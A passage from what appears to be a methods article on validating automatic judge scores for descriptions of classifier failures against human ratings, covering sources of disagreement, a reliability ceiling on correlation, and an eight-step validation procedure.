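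The same test could work for failure descriptions. A language model would read the description and predict which photographs the classifier gets wrong. A control with no description would show how well the language model could predict these errors from the photographs alone.

### Why scores and people disagree

A low correlation doesn't reveal whether the machine or the people are at fault. Four causes call for different remedies.

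| Cause | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A judge accepts a wrong answer because a sensible reason comes with it | Judge the same claim with and without the reason |
| Missing context | A rater can't tell whether a review "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly" if the review doesn't name the airline | Give people and the judge the same information, then add the missing fact |
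| Different ideas of the task | "I woke up this morning" either does or doesn't satisfy "mentions people" | Ask raters to explain their verdicts, then settle the rule and rate again |
| Noisy raters | Three crowdworkers give three different answers to a clear question | Have the same people rate some items twice, or add more raters |

The examples in the second and third rows come from D5's failures. Adding raters reduces noise but doesn't resolve a disagreement about how to interpret the task. If half of the raters think "I" counts as people and half don't, a hundred more raters will still be divided.

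Noise limits how high a correlation can go:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of people × reliability of machine)

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same items, such as the average ratings from two separate groups of people. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, even a perfect automatic score would correlate with them at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. D5's correlation of 0.71 could be close to the maximum or well below it, depending on how consistent the crowdworkers were.

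### A procedure for validating a score

1. State what the score is for. To rank tools, it needs to put them in the same order as people do. To decide whether a description passes a threshold, it also needs the right values, and D5's machine estimates would fail that requirement.

2. Sample descriptions from the whole range of scores. Take 20 from each fifth of the range, for example, instead of the 100 that the tool ranks highest. With 100 descriptions, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval from about 0.60 to 0.80. When estimating how the judge performs on a tool's ordinary output, weight each fifth by how often its scores occur there.

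3. Add plausible false descriptions. Take a true one, such as "a waterbird photographed on land", and change a detail to get "a waterbird photographed from the left". Confirm on held-out photographs that the classifier does no worse on the new group. Keep the length and style the same, and give both versions an equally convincing reason.

4. Report the verdicts on true and false descriptions separately. A judge that accepts 95 of 100 true descriptions and 40 of 100 false ones is right 77.5% of the time. So is a judge that accepts 80 and 25. The second is the better choice if acting on a false description is expensive.

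5. Measure agreement between people as a ceiling. Compare each rater's verdicts with the majority of the other raters, then compare the judge's verdicts with the same majorities. Include a judge that always gives the most common verdict. A useful judge should clearly beat this one and come close to the human raters.

6. Keep the validation set out of development. If the tool's developers choose or train descriptions using the score, collect new human ratings afterwards, because the optimised descriptions are the ones most likely to exploit the judge's mistakes.

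7. Repeat the validation whenever the judge model, its prompt or the subject matter changes. The same instruction to judge conservatively raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points in Cai and colleagues' tests and lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by 1.0. Stored human ratings make a repeat cheap, but write some new false descriptions each time, in case the new model has seen the old ones in training.

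8. Test usefulness separately. AuditBench's tool-to-agent gap and the students' unrelated fit and correctness both show that a sensible intermediate measure can fail to predict success. Give people a high-scoring and a low-scoring description of the same failure, each to a different randomly chosen group, and compare their decisions on new examples. If the groups do equally well across many failures, the score may still describe the text accurately, but it can't replace a test with users.
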